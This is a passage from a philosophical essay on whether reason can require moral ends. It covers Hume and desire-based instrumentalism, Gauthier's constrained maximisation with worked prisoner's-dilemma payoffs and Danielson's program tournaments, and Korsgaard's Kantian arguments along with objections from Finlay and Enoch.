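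Jacko's argument gives more support to the coherence claim, at least for agents who know what they value and how they rank it. The father who takes the promotion against his own ranking does make a mistake of reason. But the claim does not protect people whom nobody at the warehouse cares about, and a decision maker can always satisfy it by caring about fewer things. The argument does not support the content claim. Truth was the best candidate for a value that every rational agent must hold for its own sake, but the burglar can choose rationally without valuing it that way.

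Jacko doesn't argue for the policy claim, but he does say that neglecting moral considerations can make a strategy counterproductive. Kotarbiński came closer to doing so. In a 1971 paper that Engel quotes, he wrote that most imperatives abbreviate conditional ones. "Be careful" means that you should be careful crossing the road if you don't want to be run over. He treated "do not steal" likewise as advice for people who would rather avoid punishment and the disapproval of the honest.

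## The view that reason judges only means, and morality as a useful policy

An instrumentalist can accept most of what survives of Jacko's argument. She can agree that the father who takes the promotion against his own ranking goes wrong by his own standards, and that the miser does not. She rejects only the content claim. In her view, the miser can use reason to work out how to get what he ultimately wants, but not to find out that he ought to want something else.

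### Hume's scratched finger

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave this view its most famous illustration in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that he could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason, or choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. The second example shows that he wasn't defending selfishness. In his view, neither preference involves a mistake in reasoning.

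Hume argued that reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood. A belief can be true or false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but passions, intentions and actions represent nothing, so they can't be true or false. Hume seems to make an exception for someone who chooses means that won't work, but he went on to locate the fault in the belief behind the choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On this view, if a driver wants to get to Memphis and stays on a road that doesn't go there, his belief about the road is unreasonable, but his intention to stay on it isn't.

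It is therefore doubtful that Hume was an instrumentalist. An instrumentalist criticizes a man who knowingly gives up what he wants most for something he wants less, whereas Hume wrote that preferring one's own acknowledged lesser good isn't contrary to reason either. Many scholars read him as a sceptic about practical reason altogether. John Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel is a problem for Hume on that reading. The man intends to live and knows that the open window is his only way out, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until he burns to death. He has no false beliefs. Hume would have to reply either that this could never happen or that the man isn't irrational.

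Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, distinguishes two trends in the literature on Hume. One defends a general account of reasons for acting, often in the hope of showing that whether moral reasons bind people depends on what they want. That project doesn't rely on what Hume believed.

### Reasons that start from desires

The usual account of this kind is the desire-based theory of reasons, which holds that a person has reason to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest present intrinsic desires, taken as a whole. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. The theory has a subjective version, in which her reasons depend on what she believes about her circumstances, and an objective version, in which they depend on the facts. The versions differ when, for example, someone wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her contains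 gin, but it contains petrol. She has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it according to the subjective version, but not according to the objective one.

The theory allows more criticism of ends than Hume's remark about his finger suggests. Suppose a man wants health more than anything but intends, out of habit, to smoke a cigarette. Smoking is his end at that moment, and the theory implies that he ought not to pursue it. Only his intrinsic desires are exempt from criticism. If he did not care about his health, and no other desire counted against smoking, he would be making no mistake.

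Anyone who holds this theory must accept something very close to the presupposition claim, since a person with no intrinsic desires would have no reasons to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that instrumentalists need an original source of reasons, because a principle that only passes reasons from ends to means does not create any. Desire-based theorists say that source is what people want for its own sake. They can also accept the coherence claim, at least where people's values are among their strongest desires.

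Donald Hubin, who defends the theory that reasons come from desires and not from what is worth wanting, says in *What's Special about Humeanism* that many people are drawn to it by an argument about motivation. The argument is that reasons for acting should be the sort of thing that typically moves people to act, and desires plainly are.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams developed this thought in "Internal and External Reasons". He held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations she already has. These include not only appetites but also loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to judge things good or bad. Williams also thought that deliberation involves more than finding the means to one's ends. A person can deliberate by looking for a way to combine two ends, or by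 imagining what an outcome would be like, which may lead her to lose a desire or acquire a new one.

Williams starts from the premise that if something is a reason for a person to act, she must be able to act *for* that reason. He agrees that a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care has a reason to be kinder if thinking more clearly could lead him from his existing concerns to kindness. If it couldn't, even a successful appeal would convert him rather than correct his reasoning. A critic could still rightly call him cruel, selfish or brutal, but Williams thinks that "you have a reason to stop" adds nothing to these charges except bluff. The same would be true of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants only to make others suffer.

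This is a strong position because it doesn't require anyone to be neutral about cruelty. Philippa Foot similarly argued that a rule of etiquette applies to people whether or not they care about etiquette, but doesn't necessarily give them all a reason to obey it. An instrumentalist can say the same of moral rules and conclude that the man did wrong but reasoned well.

But Williams's argument doesn't settle what counts as sound deliberation. If every rational person could reason her way to some concern for others, whatever she cared about at the start, then everyone would have moral reasons that met his condition. He doubted that anyone could show this, but the requirement that reasons be able to motivate doesn't rule it out. That requirement supports instrumentalism only if we also assume that reasoning can't produce a new ultimate concern unless an old one leads to it. People who think that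 a man can simply come to see that his wife's pain matters will reject that assumption.

### Why accept even one requirement?

Another objection, from critics such as Jean Hampton and Korsgaard, is that instrumentalists already accept one requirement that holds no matter what a person wants, namely that people ought to take the means to their ends. This requirement can't depend on a desire to take the means to one's ends, since it applies just as much to someone who lacks that desire. Having accepted it, instrumentalists have no principled reason to be suspicious of other such requirements, including moral ones.

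Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, agrees that neither of the two can be defended without the other, and he rejects both. He denies that reason requires people to take the means to their ends, and much of his case consists of attempts to state such a requirement. Like Darwall in the case of Jo and the cleaver, he thinks that a defensible version must let people give up the end instead of taking the means. But someone who values world peace, and believes that only the slaughter of half the world's population would bring it about, shouldn't have to stop valuing peace to count as rational. So the requirement can apply only to what people *will*, not to everything they value or desire, and it is hard to say what willing is. Finlay concludes that no version can be both possible to violate and plainly reasonable to expect of people.

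Few philosophers have gone this far. James Dreier keeps the instrumental requirement and tries to explain why it deserves a status that moral requirements lack. He borrows his explanation from a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which Achilles offers a tortoise this argument:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third thing.
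- (Z) Therefore, those sides are equal to one another.

The tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he has to accept Z. Achilles adds a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C as well, and asks why he has to accept Z now. Achilles can keep adding premises forever without getting him to accept Z, because the tortoise is refusing to draw the inference, not missing a premise.

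The practical version replaces premises with ends. Suppose a woman intends to catch the 8:15 train and believes that she must leave the house now, but neither leaves nor gives up on the train. She could adopt the further end of taking the means to her ends and still not leave. Another end won't help because she doesn't apply instrumental reasoning to the ends she already has.

Dreier argues that we can't give this woman a reason to do anything. Ordinarily, I give someone a reason to leave by pointing out that leaving will get her to the train, and she has to connect the two herself. A person must therefore accept instrumental rationality before she can respond to any reason, whereas many people respond to reasons without accepting morality. Dreier infers from this that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

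This argument is quite a good answer to Hampton and Korsgaard, because it gives the instrumentalist a principled way to accept one requirement and remain suspicious of the rest. But it doesn't establish the conclusion about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a disposition to connect means with ends may be indispensable to having practical reasons, but that nothing would follow about what those reasons are. Similarly, someone must be able to hear to take spoken advice, but the advice needn't be about her hearing. If moral considerations do give people reasons, a person who never connects means with ends won't respond to those reasons either, so her failure to respond isn't evidence against them.

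The parallel with belief also counts against Dreier's view. No argument could persuade a person who refused to make even the simplest logical inferences, yet hardly anyone concludes from this that all reasons for belief are ultimately matters of logic. The fact that it is raining, for example, gives me a reason to believe that it is.

Brunero (2005) argues against both Dreier's and Peter Railton's uses of the tortoise. Railton thinks that anyone who asks why she should be practically rational is asking whether it would advance her ends, and so has already committed herself to instrumental rationality. He also thinks she can't treat this commitment as just another end to drop when she likes. Brunero objects that she could instead treat instrumental rationality as a capacity she has, and ask why she ought to use it. On Brunero's own account, instrumental rationality involves a higher-order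 commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. This explains why adding another end can't replace that commitment, but it doesn't imply that every reason is instrumental.

So these arguments don't refute instrumentalism, but its defenders haven't shown that reasons for ends are impossible. They can also reply to people who worry about its consequences that a rational person with no ultimate concern for morality may still have good reason to keep moral rules.

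### Two farmers and a constrained maximiser

Hume described a problem that any defence of morality as a useful policy has to solve. In his example, your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow, so we would both profit if I helped you today and you helped me tomorrow. But I have no kindness for you, and I know that once your harvest is in, you will have nothing to gain by helping me. So neither of us helps the other, and we both lose our harvests.

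Game theorists study the same difficulty in a simpler form, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Gauthier (1992), in *Morals by agreement*, first published in 1986, made it the centre of a theory of morality. He measured payoffs in utility, a number representing how much an agent prefers an outcome, and set the best payoff at 1 and the worst at 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player *u″*, and mutual defection gives each a smaller payoff, *u′*.

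| Payoff to you | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | *u″* | 0 |
| You defect | 1 | *u′* |

Whatever your partner does, you do better by defecting. If you both reason this way, you each get *u′*, though you could each have had *u″* by both cooperating.

Gauthier wanted to defend the traditional idea of morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. But economists identify rationality with maximizing one's interest or utility, which seems to leave no room for such a constraint. Thomas Hobbes had written about a character he called the Fool, who asks why he should keep his word when he would profit by breaking it. Hobbes thought only a powerful sovereign could restrain such people, while Gauthier thought people could restrain themselves.

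Gauthier proposed comparing dispositions for choosing. A straightforward maximiser always picks the act with the highest payoff for her, so she always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she takes to share her disposition and defects against everyone else. If people could see each other's dispositions perfectly, constrained maximisers would clearly do better, because they would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit them. But people are at best what he called translucent, meaning that others can see their dispositions, but not reliably.

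To see when constraint is advantageous, let *r* be the share of constrained people in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained people who meet recognize each other and cooperate, and let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained person when they meet. In every other encounter, both people defect and each gets *u′*.

A constrained person starts from *u′*. With probability *rp* she meets and recognizes another constrained person and gains *u″ − u′*. With probability *(1 − r)q* a straightforward maximiser exploits her, and she loses *u′*. Her expected payoff is

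*u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′*

A straightforward maximiser also starts from *u′*. She gains *1 − u′* whenever she exploits someone, which happens with probability *rq*. She can expect

*u′ + rq(1 − u′)*

Constraint pays when the first amount is larger. Subtracting *u′* from both sides and dividing by *rq(u″ − u′)* gives the condition

*p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′ / [r(u″ − u′)]*

The left side measures how well constrained people distinguish each other from exploiters. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term is the loss from meeting exploiters, which grows as constrained people become rarer.

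Suppose *u′* is 1/3, *u″* is 2/3 and *r* is 1/2. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a constrained person can expect 0.433 and a straightforward maximiser 0.400. If people are slightly worse at reading each other, so that *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, a constrained person can expect only 0.383 and a straightforward maximiser 0.433. Whether morality is advantageous in this model therefore depends on how well people judge character, and fairly small differences in that skill can reverse the answer.

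### When everyone is choosing

Whether constraint is the better policy also depends on how many other people are already constrained. With the payoffs above, the right side of the condition simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, constraint is better only if more than a third of the population is constrained. If only one person in ten is constrained, *p* has to be more than eleven times *q*.

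Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that this is a serious defect. He thinks the argument works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. She can take *r* as given because nobody else is making a choice. If everyone chooses a disposition strategically, *r* depends on all their choices, and each has to guess what the others will do.

It is easy to see the difficulty in the illustration. Here are a person's expected payoffs when *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, depending on what everybody else is like:

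| Your disposition | Others are all constrained | Others are all straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.600 | 0.267 |
| Straightforward | 0.467 | 0.333 |

This turns the prisoner's dilemma into what game theorists call a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, it is best in such a game to cooperate if your partner cooperates and to defect if your partner defects. So Gauthier's argument shows that rational people could remain moral once enough of them were, which is a considerable improvement on the case of the farmers. It doesn't show that a rational person should become constrained whatever her circumstances, since in a town of cheats she would do better as a cheat.

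In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson tested ideas like these by writing computer programs and entering them in tournaments of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. He reports that his moral programs did better than their amoral competitors. Programs are suited to such tests because one program can read another and run it to find out what it would do, which makes them almost transparent to each other, as people are not.

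A strategy that depends on the other player's strategy is surprisingly hard to write down. Suppose one program is written to do the same as its opponent and the other to do the opposite. No pair of moves satisfies both, and the programs may loop forever without making a move. Even two constrained maximisers can get stuck, because each one's move depends on whether the other will cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson built an approximation that cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors.

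But a second program, Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, did even better. It cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate in return and would defect if the reciprocal cooperator defected. It matches the constrained maximiser against most opponents, but it exploits programs that cooperate no matter what. The payoffs used above can illustrate the difference, though these figures are worked out from the strategies and are not scores from Danielson's tournaments.

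| Payoff to the program in this row | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against constrained maximiser | Against reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Constrained maximiser | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

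The reciprocal cooperator comes out ahead only because it is willing to exploit the most generous player. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive ordinary morality from self-interest. Most people think that someone's unconditional kindness is a reason to treat her well, or at least not a reason to exploit her. A policy of conditional cooperation can therefore do better than plain defection and still appall decent people.

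### Reading other people

The tournaments leave open whether people can recognize each other's dispositions well enough. Critics of Gauthier also complain that he never explains how someone could give herself a disposition to pass up future gains. The economist Robert Frank suggested an answer to both problems, arguing that emotions commit people to conduct that calculation would not support. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a friend won't cheat her even when it would pay. Because feelings show in people's faces and voices in ways that are hard to fake, others can tell that she has this disposition and are willing to deal with her.

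*Unravelling the relation between altruistic cooperativeness trait, smiles, and cooperation* explains that the ability to detect cooperative partners matters because cooperation can bring large gains, but cheaters can exploit those who cooperate. One way to study this ability is to let strangers talk, have each predict whether the others will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and compare these predictions with the choices the strangers make.

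Showing that people predict cooperation better than chance wouldn't be enough to support Gauthier. Suppose that three-quarters of the participants cooperate. Someone who always predicts cooperation will be right three-quarters of the time without being able to detect anything, and cheats could easily exploit a constrained maximiser who trusted everybody. Gauthier's argument depends on both how often people recognize cooperators and how often they mistake a cheat for one.

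The same payoffs can illustrate how good people would have to be at telling the two types apart. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1/3, and a partner's cooperation always raises it by 2/3. Suppose a constrained person recognizes another with chance *a*, mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one with chance *b*, and cooperates whenever she thinks her partner is constrained. She gains *a*/3 on average from meeting another constrained person and loses *b*/3 on average from meeting a straightforward maximiser, who gains 2*b*/3 on average from meeting her. Constraint then does better than straightforward maximisation if *a/b* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*, the same threshold as before. If half the population is constrained and people are equally good at spotting both types, constraint does better only if they are right more than 75 percent of the time. If they are right 70 percent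 of the time, it does better only when more than three-quarters of the population is already constrained.

This calculation allows for accidents in which one constrained person trusts another who doesn't trust her back. Franssen adds this accidental exploitation to Gauthier's model. In the illustration, the accidents even out because each constrained person is as likely to benefit as to suffer from one.

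### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Even if the conditions hold and constraint is advantageous, the argument still has to explain why it is rational to return help already received. Take Hume's example of the two farmers. Yesterday you helped me with my corn because you could see that I was the kind of person who would help you in return. Today I have my harvest, and nothing I do can undo your help. If I stay at home I get 1, but if I go and help you I get only 2/3.

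MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the answer in two steps. First, it is rational for a person to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people with the same disposition, because having it gives her the highest utility she can practically attain in dealing with them. Second, once she has the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it. The difficulty is with the second step, because acquiring a disposition and acting on it can have very different consequences.

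It seems clear that a belief or disposition can sometimes be rational to acquire but irrational to hold or act on. A climber who hires a hypnotist to make her overconfident chooses rationally, but her beliefs about her own ability are still irrational. Similarly, if a government is safer when its enemies believe it would answer a nuclear strike in kind, it might be rational for its leaders to become people who would retaliate. If the strike comes anyway, the disposition has failed to deter it, and launching would kill millions of people for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in another context that having a reason to have a disposition doesn't mean having a reason to manifest it on every occasion.

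Gauthier's defenders can answer that a theory of rationality ought to serve the people who follow it. In the favourable illustration, someone who judges each act by its own payoff gets 0.400, while a constrained person gets 0.433, so defenders can ask why the first person should be called the rational one. But circumstances can reward almost any way of thinking. If a billionaire paid people to become reckless with their health, becoming reckless might be a sensible way to get rich, yet drinking paint would still be unreasonable.

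It also matters whether the disposition is a psychological mechanism that a person can't override. If it is, she will cooperate, but only in the way that someone who has locked her car keys in a safe will not drive. Her earlier decision to install the mechanism was rational, but she now makes no decision that could be assessed as rational or irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one lesson of the prisoner's dilemma may be that transparent agents are better off if they can form irrevocable "action protocols". This is useful advice for someone designing an agent, but it does little to help the farmer who is still free to decide whether to go to his neighbour's field.

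Alternatively, the disposition might consist of new preferences. Perhaps the farmer has come to care about keeping faith with people who keep faith with him, which adds *v* to the value he puts on mutual cooperation. If *v* is more than 1/3, he prefers helping, at 2/3 + *v*, to staying at home, at 1. Helping is then rational by the ordinary instrumental standard, but he isn't constraining his pursuit of what he wants, because he wants to help. The two of them are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

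McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, offers a position between these. A resolute chooser settles on a plan and later carries it out because it was the plan. She isn't acting against her preferences when she does so, since having adopted the plan affects which of the available acts she prefers. This makes the farmer's choice voluntary, and it fits how people often think about promises. An instrumentalist may still ask why a plan that has already delivered its benefits should affect what the farmer prefers. If the farmer answers that he simply prefers to be someone who sticks to such plans, he has come to value fidelity for more than its results.

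### The use of not being useful

Changed preferences therefore seem the most plausible way to close the gap. Oddly for the claim that morality is a useful policy, this means that someone may best serve her other ends by ceasing to treat honesty as a means to them. Frank's emotional people do well because they don't calculate. A person who keeps her word only as long as it benefits her will break it whenever she sees a safe opportunity, and if others can recognize her motives, they will expect this and refuse to deal with her.

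So there can be instrumental reasons to hold a value non-instrumentally. An instrumentalist can say this without contradiction, just as she can advise an insomniac to stop trying to fall asleep. She can also use this point to answer the objection that her view makes everyone a schemer. If her calculations are right, a sensible schemer would take steps to stop being one, perhaps by choosing honest friends and picking up their habits.

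Once she values honesty for its own sake, the coherence claim applies to her, and she has a reason to be honest even on the rare occasion when she could get away with lying. The earlier problem about acts then looks different. Helping the neighbour is rational because she now cares about keeping faith, not because it was once in her interest to start caring.

But this argument doesn't establish the content claim. The benefits of holding a value are a reason to acquire it, but they are not evidence that it is correct. If a town rewarded people who sincerely despised foreigners, then by the same argument its residents would have a reason to learn to despise foreigners. The argument also doesn't apply to someone whom others can't read, or who is powerful enough not to need their trust. She has no instrumental reason to become honest, and if she isn't already honest, instrumentalism provides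 no other grounds for criticizing her.

### Who is party to the bargain

To get from constraint to morality, Gauthier also has to say which cooperative schemes people should keep to. He answers that they should keep to those that rational people would have agreed on. McClennen points out that Gauthier's view of what makes a cooperative arrangement fair is separate from his view that it is rational to comply with one. Most people have never taken part in such a bargain. A constrained maximiser gains by keeping the agreements that her actual partners care about, and these may be much less fair than the ones she would have made from an equal starting point. For example, a landlord whose tenants have nowhere else to go and expect nothing better can be a reliable partner while offering them very bad terms.

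People with nothing to offer are in a worse position still. If someone gains nothing from another person's cooperation, *u″* is no higher than *u′* for her, and no values of *p* and *q* make constraint worthwhile. The factory manager who is thinking of pouring solvent into the river may gain nothing from the cooperation of the families downstream. Her customers and the regulators can make her regret it, and so can the families if they have a lawyer. But if the families are poor and far away, and nobody who matters to her business will ever find out, the policy claim gives her no reason to keep the solvent out of the river.

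## The Kantian view that choosing any end commits the chooser to moral respect

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that the families downstream have a claim on the factory manager whether or not they can do anything for her. Some of his modern followers add that she could discover this by thinking about what she does whenever she chooses an end. If they are right, the miser has committed himself to respecting his neighbours by choosing to pursue money, and he contradicts himself when he treats them as tools. This would be a very strong version of the content claim, because it would apply to anyone who makes any choice.

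### Two kinds of imperative

Kant expressed the requirements of reason as imperatives. A hypothetical imperative requires an action of a person because of an end she has. For example, if she is pursuing health, it may require her to exercise. If she gives up that end, the imperative no longer applies to her. Cullity and Gaut (1997) explain in their *Introduction* to *Ethics and Practical Reason* that a categorical imperative requires an action whether or not it serves anything she wants. If there are any categorical imperatives, "don't make promises you intend to break" is probably one.

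Kant held that all moral requirements depend on a single supreme principle, which is to act only on maxims that you can at the same time will to be universal laws. A maxim is the rule a person acts on, such as "I will pour solvent into the river to save on disposal."

Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, reconstructs how Kant arrived at his supreme principle. If the rule against insincere promises held only because God commanded it, it would bind only those who must obey God. A law that binds every rational being therefore can't get its authority from another law, so it must be a law because of its own nature. Kant took this to mean its universal form. The supreme principle is therefore to act on principles that have that form.

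This kind of universality requires more than consistency about reasons. Cullity and Gaut give the example of a rational egoist, who agrees that everyone else has reason to pursue their own interests but would prefer that they didn't. The factory manager can be such an egoist and admit that the manager of the factory upstream has as good a reason to dump solvent as she does. Kant asks whether she could also *will* that the other manager dump it, and she can't if she drinks from the river.

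### Dignity and price

Kant also stated his principle as the Formula of Humanity, which tells people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. On the usual reading, "humanity" is the capacity to set ends and pursue them rationally, which both cruel and kind people have. The formula allows people to use one another as means, as long as they also treat one another as ends. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but she would use him *merely* as a means if she forced him to drive her there at gunpoint.

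In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished dignity from price. A thing has a price if an equivalent could replace it, and dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. He thought that skill and hard work have a market price and that wit and imagination have a "fancy price". Morality, in his view, has dignity, and so does humanity so far as it is capable of morality.

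The warehouse manager who chose a weight for unpaid hours put a price on her employees' time. There may be nothing wrong with that, but if the employees have dignity, she can't choose a similar weight for the employees themselves and enslave one of them when there are enough orders to fill. Dignity is therefore a final value that calls for respect and limits what people may do to promote other values.

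The manager could understand all this and still doubt that anyone has dignity. Kantians need an argument that she is already committed to believing that people have it.

### Can the means-end requirement stand alone?

One such argument, in Korsgaard's (1997) *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, starts with the instrumentalist's own principle that people ought to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard argues that nothing can require this of people unless there are also ends they are required to have. If so, it is incoherent to accept the instrumental principle as the only requirement of practical reason.

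Suppose a student decides to learn Greek, knowing that she will have to get up at six every morning to do it. The next morning she stays in bed. An instrumentalist will want to say that she has failed to take the means to her end, but she could reply that she no longer has that end. If her decision was the only thing in favour of learning Greek, nothing counts against changing her mind. Dropping the end will always be as good as getting up, so it seems she can't go wrong. To criticize her, we have to suppose that she had some reason to stick with Greek, and the instrumental principle doesn't provide one.

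The usual answer is that she can still go wrong by having an incoherent combination of attitudes. The means-end requirement has two readings, which differ in what the word "requires" applies to:

- Narrow scope: if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, then reason requires you to intend the means.
- Wide scope: reason requires that, if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you intend the means.

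The wide reading fits Darwall's point about Jo, who can become coherent by giving up the murder instead of using the cleaver. Cullity and Gaut compare this with logic. A person who accepts the premises of a valid argument must either accept its conclusion or give up a premise, but logic doesn't determine which.

On the wide reading, the student makes a mistake if she still intends to learn Greek, believes she has to get up at six, and doesn't intend to get up, but not if she really gives up Greek. So people can be irrational even if no ends are required. The wide reading does commit instrumentalists to one requirement that holds regardless of what people want, as Hampton argued, but not to a requirement to care about anything in particular.

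This seems to me a good answer to the 1997 argument, but it depends on a difference between giving up an end and merely failing to pursue it. Korsgaard has tried to explain that difference. In a passage that Finlay quotes, she says that if she always let herself be "derailed by difficulty or dread or dullness", she would never really will an end. On this view, to will an end is to commit oneself to pursuing it later, when one may be tempted to give up, and someone who never did this would be only a series of impulses.

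Finlay answers that the commitment can't be very strict. Someone who resolved as a child never to make his future children eat vegetables isn't irrational if he makes his daughter eat them thirty years later, even if he never consciously withdrew the resolution. And if people lose their agency only by *never* following through, they can often fail to do so without much harm, just as they can occasionally skip brushing their teeth. Even if Korsgaard is right that agency takes some persistence, a person can persist in almost anything, including miserliness.

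### Can anyone fail to take the means?

Korsgaard infers that because the means-end requirement is weak, further requirements must support it. Finlay rejects the requirement altogether. He thinks even the version that lets people give up the end fails, because nobody can violate it.

He argues that intending an end already includes intending whatever one believes is necessary to achieve it. Suppose a man wants to find a kitten on the floor of a dark room and believes that he has to turn on the light, which he knows will also startle the fish. He needn't intend to startle the fish, because startling them plays no part in finding the kitten. But as long as he intends to find the kitten and believes that he needs the light to do it, he will direct his efforts at turning on the light, which is what intending to turn it on consists of.

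Finlay then reinterprets the standard examples of failure. A smoker who has decided to quit can have one more cigarette and quit tomorrow, so refusing this one wasn't a necessary means. If he had resolved to quit immediately, he abandons that resolution when he lights up. Korsgaard describes a woman who is determined to get over her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when the time comes. Finlay thinks by then she no longer intends to ride.

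These are plausible descriptions of the smoker and the woman, but other cases are harder to describe this way. For example, a man knows that today is his last chance to post his passport application before a trip. He packs his suitcase, confirms the hotel, and asks a neighbour to water the plants. He keeps looking at the form on the table but doesn't post it. Finlay would have to say that he has stopped intending to travel or has lost sight of the deadline, although the only evidence for either is that he didn't post the form.

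Korsgaard offers a more general reply. She agrees that the means-end principle is constitutive of willing, which means that following it is part of what willing is. But an attempt to will something may fall short of the standards for willing. Similarly, a valid proof has no gaps, but mathematicians trying to prove things do leave gaps, and others can rightly criticize them for it.

If Finlay were right, Kantians could no longer use the means-end requirement as a model for the moral one, and instrumentalists could no longer use it as the one requirement of reason that everybody accepts.

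### What Kant got wrong, according to Korsgaard

Kant himself thought that hypothetical imperatives needed no special explanation. Anyone who wills an end also wills the means, so far as she is rational, and he apparently assumed that her desire for the end provides the motive. Only the categorical imperative seemed to him to need a "deduction", as he called it, because it was mysterious how pure reason could move anyone to act.

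Korsgaard's 2024 paper argues that this contrast rests on a mistake about hypothetical imperatives. Someone has a reason to take the means to an end because she wills the end, not because she desires it. People desire many things they have no reason to pursue, and they have no reason to take the means to those things either. A person with a duty to look after her health would have a reason to exercise even if she had no desire to be healthy. As Korsgaard and Hampton had already argued, the general principle of taking the means to one's ends isn't itself hypothetical.

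Korsgaard thinks the two principles have equal standing and both come from the nature of action. To act is to make something happen. A person's action must therefore be effective, so she must take the means to her end. It must also be her own doing, so she must act on a principle she has chosen as a law for her own conduct. Kant called this autonomy.

One might doubt that people are ever really active in this sense. Korsgaard replies that the doubt applies equally to both principles and makes no practical difference to either. She imagines a person who knows that a device in her brain is programming all her thoughts today. The person decides to work, realizes that the device must have made her choose this, and rebels by deciding to go shopping. Then she realizes that the device must have programmed the rebellion too. Trying to outguess the device won't help her decide, so she has to ignore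 it and choose as if she were free.

This is a strong reply to people who find morality mysterious and means-end reasoning ordinary. But it puts morality on the same footing as means-end reasoning only if autonomy leads to morality. So far, autonomy only requires people to act on principles they accept as laws for themselves, and the miser can say that he does. Korsgaard recognizes this gap and says that Kant still had to prove that the principles we ought to treat as laws are those we would regard as laws for anyone in our circumstances.

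### Why care about being an agent?

In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), the philosopher David Enoch raised another objection, which applies to any attempt to derive norms from the nature of action. Even if a person must follow certain norms to count as an agent, she might be content to be a "shmagent", who does something very similar to acting but without following those norms. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces around with no interest in checkmate may not be playing chess, but this is a criticism only if she has a reason to play chess.

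Kantians answer that people can't opt out of agency the way they can stop playing chess, because deciding whether to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency. A person who wonders whether to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do, and if she asks for a reason, she is already treating reasons as relevant to her decision.

Enoch doesn't think this is enough. If someone forced you to play chess, you might be unable to stop and still have no reason to try to win. The Kantian can reply that you are exercising agency even when you ask whether you have a reason to win. This reply works if being an agent requires very little. It is hard to see how somebody could sincerely ask what she has reason to do while refusing to let any answer affect what she does.

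The argument that no one can opt out of agency fails if being an agent requires respecting other people. A miser can deliberate, choose and ask for reasons without respecting anyone else. If Kantians say that he isn't an agent, then it is evidently possible to opt out of agency in their sense. If they say that he is one, then being an agent doesn't require respecting others. To show that he is still committed to respecting them, Kantians need an argument that starts from something he accepts.

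### From the worth of one's ends to the worth of everyone

Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, finds such an argument in Kant. It can be set out in steps:

1. When I choose an end, I regard it as good.
2. My ends are good only under certain conditions. (Reading detective stories in the evening is good partly because human beings get tired and need to relax.)
3. Their goodness must therefore have a source, and the demand for justification stops only at something good without any further condition.
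4. My desires can't be the source, because a desire may itself be bad.
5. I regard my ends as good when I have chosen them freely and rationally. So the source must be my capacity for rational choice, which is my humanity.
6. So I must regard my own humanity as unconditionally good.
7. Every other rational being must regard her own humanity in the same way, and on the same grounds.
8. So I must treat the humanity of every rational being as an end in itself.

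The move from step 7 to step 8 is crucial because it is where other people's humanity first gives me obligations. Some of the earlier steps are contestable too.

Critics of Korsgaard object that she separates people from their desires. She describes a reflective person as "backing up" from her desires to decide whether to act on them. The critics say that if desires are external to reason, it is unclear why they should matter to a rational decision. Pendlebury replies in *The Kantian's Desire* that desires may originate outside reason and still matter because reason gives them a role in deliberation. This would help with steps 4 and 5, because a desire could contribute to the case for an end without being what ultimately makes the end good.

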